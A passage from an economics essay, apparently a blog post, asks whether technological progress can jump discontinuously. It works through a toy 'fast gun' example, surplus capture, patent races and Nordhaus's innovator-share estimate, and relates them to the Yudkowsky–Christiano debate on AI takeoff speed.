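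Yudkowsky thinks this explains too little. He argues that whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced a mind that could master a huge range of new subjects, so such changes must be possible. Engineers have a different aim, but that doesn't show that they can build useful intermediate minds. This is a fair objection to Christiano's thesis, but it is weaker against the gun argument, which works without useful intermediates as long as someone can buy the big change early, at a high price.

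A developer that could sell a slightly worse version may still keep it off the market. The reading group's notes give secrecy as one reason, since waiting for a better version may earn more if selling an early one shows competitors how it works. People also don't always notice what they could build. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, concedes to Christiano's side that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. But he lists a few possible exceptions, including Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and wheels on suitcases. Wheels and suitcases were both cheap long before anybody made a success of combining them, and in the meantime no slightly worse version caught on, despite the potential profit.

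## The argument that producers capture all the surplus

The first firm to sell wheeled suitcases successfully could have charged extra for them. If no other firm had been able to make them, it could have raised the price until travellers hardly cared whether they bought one or kept carrying the old kind. Their luggage would have been much easier to move, but they would have paid the full value of that improvement.

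The general argument is that every buyer has a next-best alternative and will pay for a new good only up to the price at which the two are equally attractive. A producer without rivals can charge that price. The producer then captures all the surplus, and buyers see no jump in value per dollar, however useful the new good is.

In the gun example, an army with 100 to spend can buy a hundred old guns, worth 100 in total, so it will pay at most 100 for one fast gun. More generally, if an old gun is worth v and sells for p, and a fast gun is worth V, the army will pay at most V × p/v for the fast gun. At that price it gets v/p of value per dollar, the same as from old guns.

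This assumes that the army can always spend its money on more old guns. Suppose instead that a guard can use only one gun, and that an old gun is worth $3 to him and sells for $1. Buying it leaves him a surplus of $2, so he will pay up to $98 for a fast gun worth $100. At that price, his value per dollar falls from 3 to about 1.02. An army that can keep buying old guns would pay only about $33 for the fast gun, and would still get 3 per dollar. So when the seller captures the whole gain, the buyer's value per dollar stays the same or falls.

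In this argument, a good is worth the highest price a buyer would pay for it. Ekelund and Hébert (1985), in *Consumer surplus*, trace this measure to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wanted to know in the 1840s whether public works such as bridges and canals were worth building. Dupuit defined a thing's utility as the most someone would pay for it. One could find a bridge's utility by raising the toll step by step and counting how many people still crossed. A toll-keeper who charged each traveller the most that traveller would pay would capture the whole value of the bridge.

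Another engineer, Louis Bordas, objected in 1847 that this sum depends on a person's income and on the prices of other goods. The price of the alternative therefore limits what a seller can capture. If the price of an old gun fell to 0.5, an army could get 200 of value for 100, and the most it would pay for a fast gun would drop from 100 to 50.

AI Impacts comes close to assuming that producers capture all the surplus when it says that the maker of a fast gun "can earn a hundred times more for it than a lesser gun". But it does not conclude that manufacturers keep the surplus, because it expects them to have spent nearly all of it on making the gun.

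*Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later exchange in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, addresses capture more directly. The participants discussed whether people could have foreseen that the Wright brothers would capture little of the value of flight, which would explain why no large industry was racing to build planes. A reader commented that the brothers could have captured far more. They had the best flying technology in 1906, but in this reader's view they lost their lead by fighting competitors over patents. The reader thinks inventors capture value by turning a technical lead into a monopoly, and could not name a company outside medicine that had dominated an industry mainly through lawsuits. If the reader is right, the share of value an inventor captures depends on business skill as well as on the invention, and an investor would find it hard to predict.

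### Who gets the gain

In year 5 a fast gun costs 50 in total and is worth 100, so it creates a surplus of 50 whatever its price. A sole seller charges about 100 and keeps the surplus. If several manufacturers compete, and each has to recover its full costs, the price falls to 50 and the army keeps the surplus. A sole seller facing a single large army might have to bargain and settle on a price between 50 and 100.

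| Market in year 5 | Price | Army's value per dollar | Army's surplus | Sellers' surplus | Value per dollar of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole seller | 100 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Even bargain | 75 | 1.33 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| Competing sellers | 50 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 2 |

The army's value per dollar depends on the price, but value per dollar of total cost is 2 in every case. A sole seller earns two dollars of revenue for each dollar of cost, and its owners can spend the extra dollar on food or hospitals, as the army could have. So when the seller captures the whole surplus, buyers may see no gain, but the gain still exists. It disappears only if somebody spends it on higher costs. If rivals had rushed the gun to market in year 4, for example, it would have cost 100, leaving no surplus to capture.

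Competition could in principle push the price below 50. Once two manufacturers have built their factories, each gains from selling another gun at any price above the unit cost of 2. If the price fell to 2, they would never recover the other 48 they had spent on each gun. A manufacturer who expects such a price war will not build the second factory.

### When makers collect only part of the value

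The capture share also affects when the gun appears. Suppose imitators force the price down soon after launch, so a manufacturer expects to collect only 25, a quarter of the gun's value. In year 4 the gun costs 100 and nobody builds it. In year 5 it is worth twice what it costs, but a manufacturer would still lose 25 on every gun. Production starts in year 6, when the cost reaches 25. Value per dollar of total cost then jumps to 4 from 1, where it had stayed while the army could buy only old guns. If old guns had been improving by 1% a year, the jump would equal about 140 years of progress.

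If makers can collect a share s of the value V and they compete to be first, they start when the total cost falls to sV. Value per dollar of total cost is then V/(sV), or 1/s.

| Share of value that makers collect | Year of first sale | Total cost per gun | Value per dollar of total cost: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 100 | 1 → 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 1 → 2 |
| 25% | 6 | 25 | 1 → 4 |
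| 10% | 7.3 | 10 | 1 → 10 |

The best value that money could buy still rises smoothly from year 4, as in the case for continuity, but nobody offers it unless the army itself pays for the development. Partial capture is therefore more likely to make value per dollar jump for goods that many small buyers use than for weapons that a government commissions.

The factor of 1/s is correct only if the old gun's makers captured its full value. Suppose instead that an old gun that sells for 1 is worth 4. The army already gets 4 in value per dollar, so it will pay at most 25 for a fast gun, even to a sole seller. Manufacturers again start in year 6, but value per dollar is 4 both before and after. In general, the factor is the old good's capture share divided by the new good's. A low capture share causes a jump only if it is lower than the old good's share, for example because the new good is easier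 to copy.

A developer may also lose value to other producers instead of to buyers. Suppose the army pays 100 for every fast gun, but three out of four are copies made by rivals who did none of the research. Ignoring unit costs, the developer earns 100 for every four guns sold, so it waits until the research costs 25 per gun. Value per dollar of total cost then jumps to 4, while the army's value per dollar stays at 1 and the rivals collect the surplus. Producers as a group capture everything, but value per dollar of total cost still jumps because the firm that paid for the research captures only a quarter.

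### One price for many buyers

A seller with no imitators may still fail to collect the full value, because buyers differ in what they would pay and the seller has to charge them all the same price. Kremer and Snyder (2018), in *Worst-Case Bounds on R&D and Pricing Distortions*, work through a simple case drawing on earlier work by the economist Paul Romer. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the total number of buyers is set to 1 (representing, say, one million people). At a price of p, 1 − p of them buy. The firm pays an upfront cost, k, and each copy then costs nothing to make.

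The firm's revenue is p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 1/2. At that price, half of potential buyers buy, and revenue is 1/4. They value the product at 3/4 on average and pay 1/2, so together they keep a surplus of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Serving the other half would cost nothing, so leaving them out wastes another 1/8. If everyone had the product, its total value would be 1/2.

If the upfront cost k falls gradually, as the cost of the fast gun does, the firm stays out of the market while k is above 1/4 because it could not recover the money. When k reaches 1/4, the firm enters and just breaks even, but buyers gain a surplus of 1/8. Net surplus, the value people get minus the upfront cost, therefore jumps from 0 to 1/8.

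Suppose instead that the firm can charge every buyer exactly what the product is worth to that buyer, which economists call first-degree price discrimination. Its revenue is then 1/2, so it enters as soon as k falls to 1/2. At that point the value created equals the cost, so net surplus starts at zero and rises smoothly as k falls further.

| Upfront cost, k | Net surplus with one price | Net surplus with full capture |
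|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 (firm enters) |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| just above 0.25 | 0 | almost 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 (firm enters) | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.40 |

The jump under a single price is a sign that the product was delayed. Full capture produces more total surplus at every cost below 1/2, though all of it goes to the firm. Kremer and Snyder are interested in the surplus lost under a single price. When k is just above 1/4, a single price leaves people without a product that could have brought them a net gain of almost 1/4, half of its total value.

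The example also agrees with the formula for partial capture. The copies the firm sells are worth 3/8 to their buyers, and the firm collects 1/4, or two thirds of that value. If the buyers had been getting 1 of value per dollar elsewhere, value per dollar of total cost rises from 1 to 1.5 when the firm enters. A field improving by 1% a year would take about 40 years to make the same gain.

A government could remove the delay without letting the firm discriminate. In Kremer and Snyder's example, it pays the firm a subsidy of 1/2 for each copy if the firm charges only the unit cost, which is zero. Everybody takes a copy, the firm collects 1/2, and it enters as soon as k falls to 1/2. This assumes that the taxes funding the subsidy do no harm. The subsidy works because investment is efficient when each investor receives everything the investment adds. Kremer and Snyder credit the economists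 Makowski and Ostroy with perhaps the clearest statement of this principle.

In some markets, it is much harder for producers to capture the surplus. In Kremer and Snyder's analysis, the worst market for a seller is one in which each doubling of the price halves the number of willing buyers. Suppose one person would pay 8 for a product, one would pay 4, two would pay 2 each, and four would pay 1 each. The product would be worth 20 in total if all eight had it, but a seller who must choose one price gets only 8, whether it sells one copy at 8, two at 4, four at 2 or eight at 1.

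Those four prices are equally profitable for the seller, but they have very different results when the upfront cost falls to 8 and the product appears. If the seller charges 1, all eight people buy, and value per dollar of total cost is 20/8, or 2.5. If it charges 8, only the person who values the product most buys it, and value per dollar is 1, so there is no jump. The seller collects 40% of the possible value either way. Partial capture creates a jump only when buyers receive value they haven't paid for, and people who are priced out receive none. Kremer and Snyder find that a small shift of buyers from high to low valuations can switch such a market from the most wasteful price to one at which everybody buys.

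They think such markets may be common, because incomes and the sizes of cities and firms roughly follow this pattern. Assuming that people's valuations of a product follow the world distribution of income, they found that up to 72% of the possible surplus could be lost for a good that costs almost nothing to copy, such as software. A seller with one worldwide price would then collect only about 28% of the possible value. Even if that seller served everyone, value per dollar of total cost would be at most about 3.6 on the day the product appeared. These figures come from an assumption about demand, not from sales data.

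Kremer and Snyder also allow part of the upfront cost to be a payment that uses up no resources, such as a licensing fee or a bribe, which weakens the claim that spending absorbs the gain. Suppose a manufacturer spends 100 on each fast gun, with 60 going to labour and materials and 40 to a patent owner as a fee. The manufacturer breaks even and the army's value per dollar is still 1, but each dollar's worth of resources has produced about 1.67 of value. The patent owner receives the part of the gain that was not spent on resources.

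### Drastic and non-drastic inventions

The firm in Kremer and Snyder's example has no close competitor, so it can charge whatever price earns it the most, but the maker of a fast gun has to compete with old guns. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow analysed this kind of competition for an invention that lowers the cost of an existing product. If the inventor's most profitable price is below the old cost of production, the invention is drastic. The inventor charges that price, the old producers close, and buyers gain. If the most profitable price is above the old cost, the invention is non-drastic. The inventor then has to charge slightly less than the old cost to keep the old producers out, and buyers gain almost nothing.

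Ekelund and Hébert recount an example from Bordas's dispute with Dupuit, in which a new process cuts the price of stockings from 6 francs to 3, and a customer who used to buy four pairs might now buy seven. Suppose that the customer buys 10 − p pairs at a price of p francs, which fits both figures, that all customers are alike, and that one firm holds a patent on the process. Its cost is 3 francs a pair, and without competition its most profitable price would be 6.50. But other firms can still make stockings the old way for 6 francs, so it charges just under 6, sells four pairs to each customer and makes a profit of about 12 francs on each customer. Customers gain from the lower cost only when the patent expires and the price drops to 3 francs, which raises their value per franc from about 1.33 to 2.17.

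The invention would be drastic only if the process cut the cost below 2 francs. Even if stockings cost nothing to make, the patent holder would lower the price only to 5 francs, where it would earn 25 francs from each customer instead of 24 at the old price. Each customer would then get 37.50 francs' worth of stockings for 25 francs, instead of 32 francs' worth for 24, so value per franc would rise from 1.33 to 1.5. If the old cost had been 4 francs instead of 6, even a process that made stockings at no cost would have been non-drastic, and the price would have stayed at 4.

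Whether buyers gain therefore depends on how much more they would buy at a lower price, as well as on how much better the new technology is. In the gun example, a lower price brings the seller no extra sales, because the army will replace its old guns at any price up to 100 and wants no more fast guns at 50 than at 100. A sole seller has no reason to charge less than 100, even though the gun is a hundred times as useful. Assuming that the seller captures all the surplus is reasonable for a market like this, but less reasonable if a lower price would bring in many new buyers, as often happens when a product finds a new use.

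Arrow's distinction also helps predict whether net surplus will jump. Suppose rivals compete to develop the stocking process while the development cost per customer slowly falls. One of them develops it when that cost reaches 12 francs, which is all the profit per customer it will bring. Neither the developer nor the customers gain anything at that point, so net surplus does not jump. Yet the process could have brought a gain of 16.50 francs per customer if stockings had then sold for 3 francs. Customers do gain when a drastic invention arrives. If the process made stockings free to produce, a developer would pay up to 25 francs per customer for it, and each customer's surplus would jump from 8 francs to 12.50.

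Arrow also showed that an existing monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer. A monopolist making stockings the old way charges 8 francs a pair, sells two pairs to each customer and earns 4 francs per customer. With the new process it would charge 6.50, sell three and a half pairs and earn 12.25, a gain of 8.25. A newcomer competing with ordinary producers would gain 12, because it has no existing profit to replace. A protected monopolist therefore waits until the development cost has fallen further, to 8.25 francs per customer. When it adopts the process, it cuts its price, and each customer's surplus jumps from 2 francs to about 6.

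### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus produced the best-known estimate of how much innovators capture, studying American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. NBER's summary of his results, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, reports that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation. Nordhaus measured "Schumpeterian profits", which are the profits a firm earns by innovating, beyond a normal return on its investment.

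Nordhaus treated productivity growth as the gain from innovation and estimated how much of it firms kept as profit instead of passing it on in lower prices. The figure of 2.2% combines two estimates. Innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain, and Nordhaus judged that these profits then shrink by around 20% a year as rivals catch up. Suppose an innovation brings a benefit of 1 every year forever, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The whole benefit is worth 1/0.10, or 10, today. Profits that start at 0.07 and shrink by 20% a year are worth 0.07/(0.10 + 0.20), or about 0.23. The innovator's share is therefore about 2.3%, close to Nordhaus's figure.

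Nordhaus also used the capture share to ask what could have justified the rise in share prices during the internet boom. In an example that NBER describes, the "new economy" makes up 5% of output, and its productivity growth suddenly rises from 5% to 15% a year, at no cost. This would at first add about $75 billion a year in surplus. If entrepreneurs in the new economy could keep 90% of the surplus, their companies would be worth $6 trillion more, which is close to the actual rise in share values between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2%, the increase would be about $150 billion, scaling in proportion. Investors who overestimate the capture share can therefore spend far too much on a technology even if it is as useful as they expect.

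If makers of the fast gun could collect only 2.2% of its value, they would wait until its cost fell to 2.20, about nine and a half years after the start. Value per dollar of total cost would then jump from 1 to 45. We should not expect jumps like this throughout the economy, because Nordhaus's figure is an average, so innovators presumably captured a similar share of the value of the older goods that new ones replace. When the two shares are equal, the jump disappears.

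The figure also differs from the capture share in the gun example, which counts all of a maker's revenue, including the part that covers development and production costs. Schumpeterian profit is only what remains after those costs and a normal return. If rivals spend 100 to develop and make a gun that sells for its full value of 100, they capture all of that value but earn no Schumpeterian profit. A low profit figure could therefore mean that buyers received most of the gain, or that innovators collected much of it and spent it competing to develop the product first. The second explanation can't account for everything, because American living standards rose enormously after the war, which would hardly have happened if buyers had received almost none of the gain. But the 2.2% figure doesn't show how much of the gain was spent on development.

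Productivity also grows for reasons that no innovating firm paid for, such as publicly funded research and better schooling. If some of that growth is counted in the total, innovators kept more than 2.2% of the value of their own inventions. The 2.2% is also an average for the whole economy, and a forecaster would need the share for the product in question. That share is probably very different for a patented drug than for an easily copied way of organising a warehouse.

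People have drawn different lessons from the estimate. A commentary at Econlib (2004) took it as proof that entrepreneurs get "a raw deal". It also noted that the rest of the gain goes to other producers as well as consumers, so the innovator's 2.2% share doesn't mean that buyers get the other 97.8%. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026) used the same figure to defend high profits. It argues that firms must expect enough profit before they invest, and that their successes must also pay for their failures. In the United States, for example, only 13.8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval.

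Ignoring failures can make a successful product look like a much better bargain than it was. Suppose that only one in seven attempts to build a fast gun succeeds, nobody can tell beforehand which one will, and every attempt costs the same. Even if a manufacturer can collect the full 100 from a success, it will spend no more than about 14 on each attempt. If it spends that much, the successful gun considered alone yields 100 of value for 14 of cost, or about 7 per dollar. But all seven attempts together cost about 100, so the overall value per dollar is still about 1.

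## Why equilibrium and out-of-equilibrium analyses disagree

The fast gun's value per dollar stays at about 1, failures included, if manufacturers spend as much on the attempt as a success is worth. An economist would say this happens "in equilibrium", but the phrase can refer to three different adjustments, any of which can be complete while the others are not. Prices have adjusted when buyers want exactly as many guns as manufacturers offer. Investment has adjusted when another dollar spent on developing guns would earn only a normal return. Beliefs have adjusted when people know where the threshold is and how much a gun beyond it is worth.

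The case for continuity contains several claims, and they depend on different adjustments.

| Claim | Prices | Investment | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best value that money could buy does not jump | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| The buyer's value per dollar does not jump | must have adjusted | not needed | buyers must know what the gun is worth |
| Value per dollar of total cost does not jump | manufacturers must expect a high price | must have adjusted, with rivals free to enter | investors must know about the threshold in time |

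The best value that money could buy rises smoothly as long as the cost of a fast gun falls continuously, even if nobody has thought of building one. If the seller charges 100, a buyer's value per dollar stays at 1 whether or not anyone has invested sensibly. The claim about total cost needs the strongest assumptions, because rivals must foresee the gain, expect to capture nearly all of it, and spend that much before the first sale. Value per dollar of unit cost can still jump under any of the three adjustments.

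### Waiting and racing

Even after all three adjustments are complete, whether value per dollar jumps depends on who is allowed to invest. *Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) compares the best time to introduce an invention with the time when competing developers would introduce it.

Suppose an invention has a one-time cost of C and its developer collects all the benefits. The benefits are worth b per year, and b grows at a rate g because the market is growing. Money invested elsewhere earns r, which is higher than g. If the developer invests when the yearly benefit is b, the present value of all benefits from then on is b/(r − g).

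A sole developer can choose the date freely. Waiting another year gives up b but saves rC, the return the money can earn elsewhere, so the developer waits until b = rC. Rivals can't wait that long. As long as b/(r − g) is greater than C, one of them can profit by moving slightly earlier than the others, so the first enters when b = (r − g)C.

Let C be $100 million, r 10% and g 5%.

| | Racing rivals | Sole developer |
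|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit at entry | $5 million | $10 million |
| Present value of benefits at entry | $100 million | $200 million |
| Value per dollar of cost | 1 | 2 |
| Date of entry | year 0 | about year 14 |

Both outcomes are equilibria, since everyone knows the facts and nobody would gain by acting differently. Yet value per dollar starts at 1 in the race, no better than an ordinary investment, and at 2 when one developer controls the date. The general formula for the sole developer is r/(r − g), where g is the growth rate of benefits, so the gap between the two equilibria widens as benefits grow faster. The sole developer's figure is 1.25 when g is 2% and 5 when g is 8%.

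In AI Impacts' gun example, competition uses up the prize by making manufacturers build a more expensive gun. Here the invention costs $100 million either way, and the waste comes from building it too early. For the first 14 years, the winner of the race receives less than the $10 million a year that the money could have earned elsewhere. At year 0, those losses have a present value of $25 million, equal to the present value of the extra earnings after year 14, so rent dissipation is complete.

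*First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, by the legal economist David Haddock, explains the same logic with farmland. A farmer's labour and equipment produce 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would produce less at first, but the amount rises by 10 every year. The best plan is to move when the western plot also yields 200. But if the land belongs to whoever occupies it first, someone will accept 190 for a year to secure it, someone else will go a year earlier for 180, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, the winner moves ten years too early, when the plot yields only 100, and the early losses cancel the whole value of owning it.

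The fast gun gives an even larger gap between the two equilibria, because its cost falls quickly. Suppose the army will place one large order whenever the gun is ready, and a manufacturer without rivals discounts profits at 10% a year. Discounted to year 0, the manufacturer's profit per gun would be 31 if it launched in year 5, 42 in year 6, 45 in year 7 and 44 in year 8. It therefore launches in year 7, when a gun costs 12.50, and value per dollar of total cost jumps from 1 to 8. Racing rivals would have launched in year 4, without a jump.

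### How complete is the race?

Governments can stop a race by selling the prize in advance. Haddock describes how the United States auctioned mineral rights on its continental shelf, and Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, reports that Barzel suggested doing the same with exclusive rights to develop a technology. If the government auctioned the right to the $100 million invention in year 0, bidders would pay up to $25 million for it. The winner would then wait until year 14 to develop the invention. Counting the auction payment, the winner's value per dollar is 1, as in the race. But the payment uses no labour or materials, so each dollar's worth of resources still produces $2 of value.

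A patent that expires weakens the race without stopping it. With a 20-year patent, the developer collects only about 63% of the present value of the invention's benefits. Racing rivals then enter when the yearly benefit is $7.9 million, and value per dollar starts at 1.58. A patent of about 14 years would make them enter at the best moment, with a value per dollar of 2. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, adds that racing to patent an invention sooner also makes the patent expire sooner, so some of the gain goes to consumers instead of being spent on the race.

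Rivals are also rarely identical. Hsu and Lambrecht, in *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, review models in which the more efficient of two firms enters just before its rival would break even. If the rival would have to spend $100 million and the efficient firm only $60 million, the efficient firm can wait until the yearly benefit is almost $5 million. It then gets $100 million of benefits for $60 million, or $1.67 per dollar spent. If the efficient firm had to spend only $40 million, it would enter when the yearly benefit reached $4 million, just as it would without a rival.

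What firms know about each other matters too. When each firm knows its own cost but can only guess the other's, it may enter at any time between the racing date and the date a sole developer would choose. Hsu and Lambrecht study a case in which a newcomer knows the established firm's cost, but the established firm doesn't know the newcomer's. They find that even a slight chance of losing the patent makes the established firm invest as soon as investing is no worse for it than being beaten. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, however, rivals who can watch each other closely may not compete at all. If a firm that falls behind can't overtake, it gives up even when the leader's head start is small. If firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, the follower stays in the race because it may pass the leader unseen.

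Land rushes provide some evidence that people race as Barzel expected. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses records of over 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and one lottery to show that settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. This supports the idea that competitors spend more when the prize is larger. But every settler knew about the land, so the data don't show how competitors behave when few of them know there is a prize.

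### Taking the adjustments away

We can see what each adjustment contributes by starting from a market in which all three are complete and removing one at a time. In year 5 a fast gun costs 50 in total. Several manufacturers compete, the price is 50, and the army gets 2 of value per dollar. Then an ally unexpectedly orders as many guns as the army does, and the factories can't make enough for both.

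If prices adjust immediately, the two armies bid against each other until a gun costs 100. But suppose the first army has a contract that fixes its price at 50 for two years. It keeps getting 2 of value per dollar, and it could resell each gun to its ally at a profit of 50. When the contract ends, its value per dollar falls to 1. Under the contract, the army gains 50 per gun that the manufacturers would otherwise have earned, and the total surplus is the same either way.

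Capacity affects both sides of the ratio. Suppose there is no contract, and new factories take two years to build. Until they open, both armies pay 100, and the owners of the existing factories make 50 on every gun. In year 7 the new factories can supply guns at a total cost of 12.50, and competition pushes the price down to that cost. The first army's value per dollar goes from 2 to 1 and then to 8. Value per dollar of total cost also goes from 2 to 8 when the new factories open, because every gun made before then comes from a factory built at year-5 costs. The owners of the old factories gain for two years and then have to sell at the new price.

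The largest jump occurs when beliefs fail to adjust. If nobody notices the threshold until year 8, the army keeps buying old guns, which give 1 unit of value per dollar, while the cost of a fast gun falls to 6.25. When somebody then builds a fast gun, value per dollar of total cost jumps from 1 to 16. In a field that had been improving by 1% a year, this would be about 280 years of progress. Each further year that nobody noticed the threshold would have doubled the jump.

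The army may have to wait to benefit. If only one manufacturer notices, it charges 100 and earns 93.75 on each gun, and the army still gets 1 of value per dollar. If rivals need a year to catch up, competition then brings the price down to the cost, which has fallen to about 3.13. The army's value per dollar jumps from 1 in year 8 to 32 in year 9, after four years in which it could have had better guns for its money.

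This example assumes that the gun's cost falls even though nobody is trying to build it, for instance because other industries are improving steel and machine tools. If the cost falls only when people work on fast guns, an unnoticed threshold stays expensive to reach, and discovering it does not offer unusually high value per dollar. Basic science may provide real cases of a late discovery with a large effect, such as nuclear fission.

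People can also agree on the facts about the unnoticed threshold and still disagree about the word "equilibrium". In year 7 no manufacturer sees a way to earn more, so the market looks settled. Someone who takes equilibrium to require correct beliefs will say that the market is far from equilibrium, and that the jump in year 8 is its return to equilibrium.

If only one person notices the threshold, there may be no jump at all. Haddock considers someone who knows a plot is worth more than other people think. This person would like to wait for the best moment but must move before the next-best-informed person does. A gun manufacturer that expects its rivals to notice the threshold in year 6 will launch just before then, when a gun costs about 25, and value per dollar will jump to 4. If it has no idea what its rivals know, it may play safe and launch in year 4, when all it gains is the certainty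 of being first.

### When buyers don't know where the threshold is

People may know that a breakthrough is possible without knowing what it will take. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthrough* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) models a firm with this problem as it chooses between investing in the existing technology and waiting for a better one. The paper mentions aircraft as an example of a technology whose development depends on its customers' market. An airline, say, can buy today's planes or wait for a new design that will appear once air traffic is heavy enough. Two developers with the same cost race to supply the design, so one of them builds it as soon as its share of the gain covers that cost. The airline doesn't know the cost, so it can't tell how much traffic is needed.

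When traffic reaches a new record, the breakthrough could come at any moment, so the airline waits. If traffic then declines, the airline learns nothing more about the developers' cost until traffic passes the old record. If traffic declines far enough, the airline stops waiting and buys today's planes. The airline may therefore wait when traffic rises through a certain level but buy when traffic falls back to that same level. Décamps and colleagues conclude that firms should invest in new technologies of this kind during booms and in existing ones during busts. If development is cheaper or the new design is more valuable, the airline waits longer before buying the old one.

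The airline's ignorance doesn't delay the new plane, because the developers know what it will cost them. But if every airline waits, they all go straight from old planes to the new one, and the improvement looks larger than if they had bought the intermediate model.

Value can also jump in this model even though the developers race until they only break even, because racing can use up the developer's share of the gain but not the airline's. In the basic version, the airline and the winning developer split the gain equally, so a developer who has to spend $1 billion waits until the new plane brings a gain of $2 billion. When the plane appears, each dollar of development cost has produced $2 of gain.

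### Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether investment finds the prize

The racing equilibrium is a good guide to the future if people usually see large prizes early and compete for them, but the example of the unnoticed threshold is a better guide if people often miss such prizes. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 exchange disagreeing about which happens more often.

Christiano expects leaps mainly in fields where people have spent little, because the leading projects in a large field already know the useful tricks. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions by the time AI is close to transforming the world. Anyone who wanted to surprise the market would have to outdo that entire effort. A newcomer with a faster-improving method might still overtake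 the leaders, but Christiano is betting that people will start using such a method while it is still slightly worse than the old one, so that it brings no leap when it takes over.

Yudkowsky uses the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could find out but few know. In Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's thesis requires AGI to have no secrets. Everyone who matters must know which path leads there and how profitable it will be, and they must all start investing as soon as it is profitable. Yudkowsky finds this world coherent and has written fiction about one like it, called "dath ilan". When a pandemic threatens there, vaccine factories are already in place because somebody worked out in advance how much they would earn. He thinks the response to Covid-19 showed how far the real world is from this.

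In his view, new technology often comes from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The world was spending a great deal on machines for travel when the Wright brothers built their plane, and on military research when physicists built the first nuclear pile, but very little of that money went to planes or nuclear piles. Similarly, somebody might spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even if AI research as a whole costs $1 trillion.

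Much therefore depends on how broadly one defines a field. Gun manufacturers could spend billions a year on guns without spending anything on the one steel that a fast gun needs. Investment across the whole industry would look ample, and the jump would come as a surprise. Someone defending Christiano could say afterwards that research on that steel had been a small field, but that would have been little help in forecasting the jump. A fairer test would compare the total value of an industry's research, including its failures, with everything the industry spends. Christiano expects the two to be similar when many people are competing. That could well be true on average even if a few discoveries return thousands of times their cost, and in the case of AGI the two men are arguing about those exceptions.

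Haddock's analysis of property helps show where Christiano and Yudkowsky each have the stronger case. He distinguishes assets that people can describe before they become valuable, such as the floor of the North Sea or the surface of the Moon, from assets that nobody can yet describe. In the eighteenth century, for example, no government could have auctioned the radio spectrum and no investor could have raced to claim it. Christiano's expectation is reasonable for prizes like the sea floor, and the example of the Oklahoma settlers supports it. Yudkowsky's secrets are more like the radio spectrum, since they are facts of nature that can surprise investors who respond perfectly to everything they know.

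Yudkowsky also gives a reason why people might not invest even when the payoff is obvious. He believes the economy blocks small improvements and rewards only those "large enough to bypass bureaucratic structures". He says a currency 10% better than the early digital currency e-gold would have been illegal, whereas Bitcoin could ignore regulators for long enough to grow. If regulators keep moderately useful AI off the market, it earns little and attracts little investment, and the first AI to have a large effect will be one that no longer needs permission. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors have plenty of room for improvement, and that it is unlikely every country would refuse to build them.

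They agree on the consequences of such a blockage. Christiano said a very abrupt takeoff would be likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. In the gun example, value per dollar jumps from 1 to 16 in year 8 whether a ban ends that year or nobody notices the threshold until then, provided that costs keep falling in the meantime.

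Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about Nvidia, which makes the graphics processors on which most AI runs. Christiano thought Nvidia was selling them at about ten times their cost. Yudkowsky said this did not look like Christiano's kind of world. A markup like that can persist when prices have adjusted but investment has not. Every chip sells at the going price, but a successful rival could still make a fortune. Christiano answered that the potential profit had been modest until then because Nvidia had not sold many processors, and he expected competitors to erode the markup as the market grew. He admitted that he had made the same bet over the previous year and lost, as his semiconductor shares rose by 50% and Nvidia by 70%. Yudkowsky pointed to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, as another firm whose lead rivals had not closed despite investing billions.

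Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on what to measure. Christiano expected the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky suggested a bet that he would win if the income looked jumpier than that, but he worried that the bet would be unfair to him because income is not the same as the gains from trade. If several companies sell similar assistants, competition may keep their earnings far below the value that programmers receive, even if the technology improves. Revenue could therefore rise smoothly even if value per dollar jumped.

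### Supply and demand that never settle

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether investment will have caught up by the time a threshold arrives. Steven Byrnes argues that in a market for AGI labour, investment might never catch up.

He starts with an ordinary market, the one for socks. If demand quadruples overnight, socks become expensive because new factories take weeks or months to build. Once they open, the price returns to roughly where it began. During the shortage there is a profitable opportunity that nobody has yet been able to take, but an economist who ignores the shortage will still be right about the long run.

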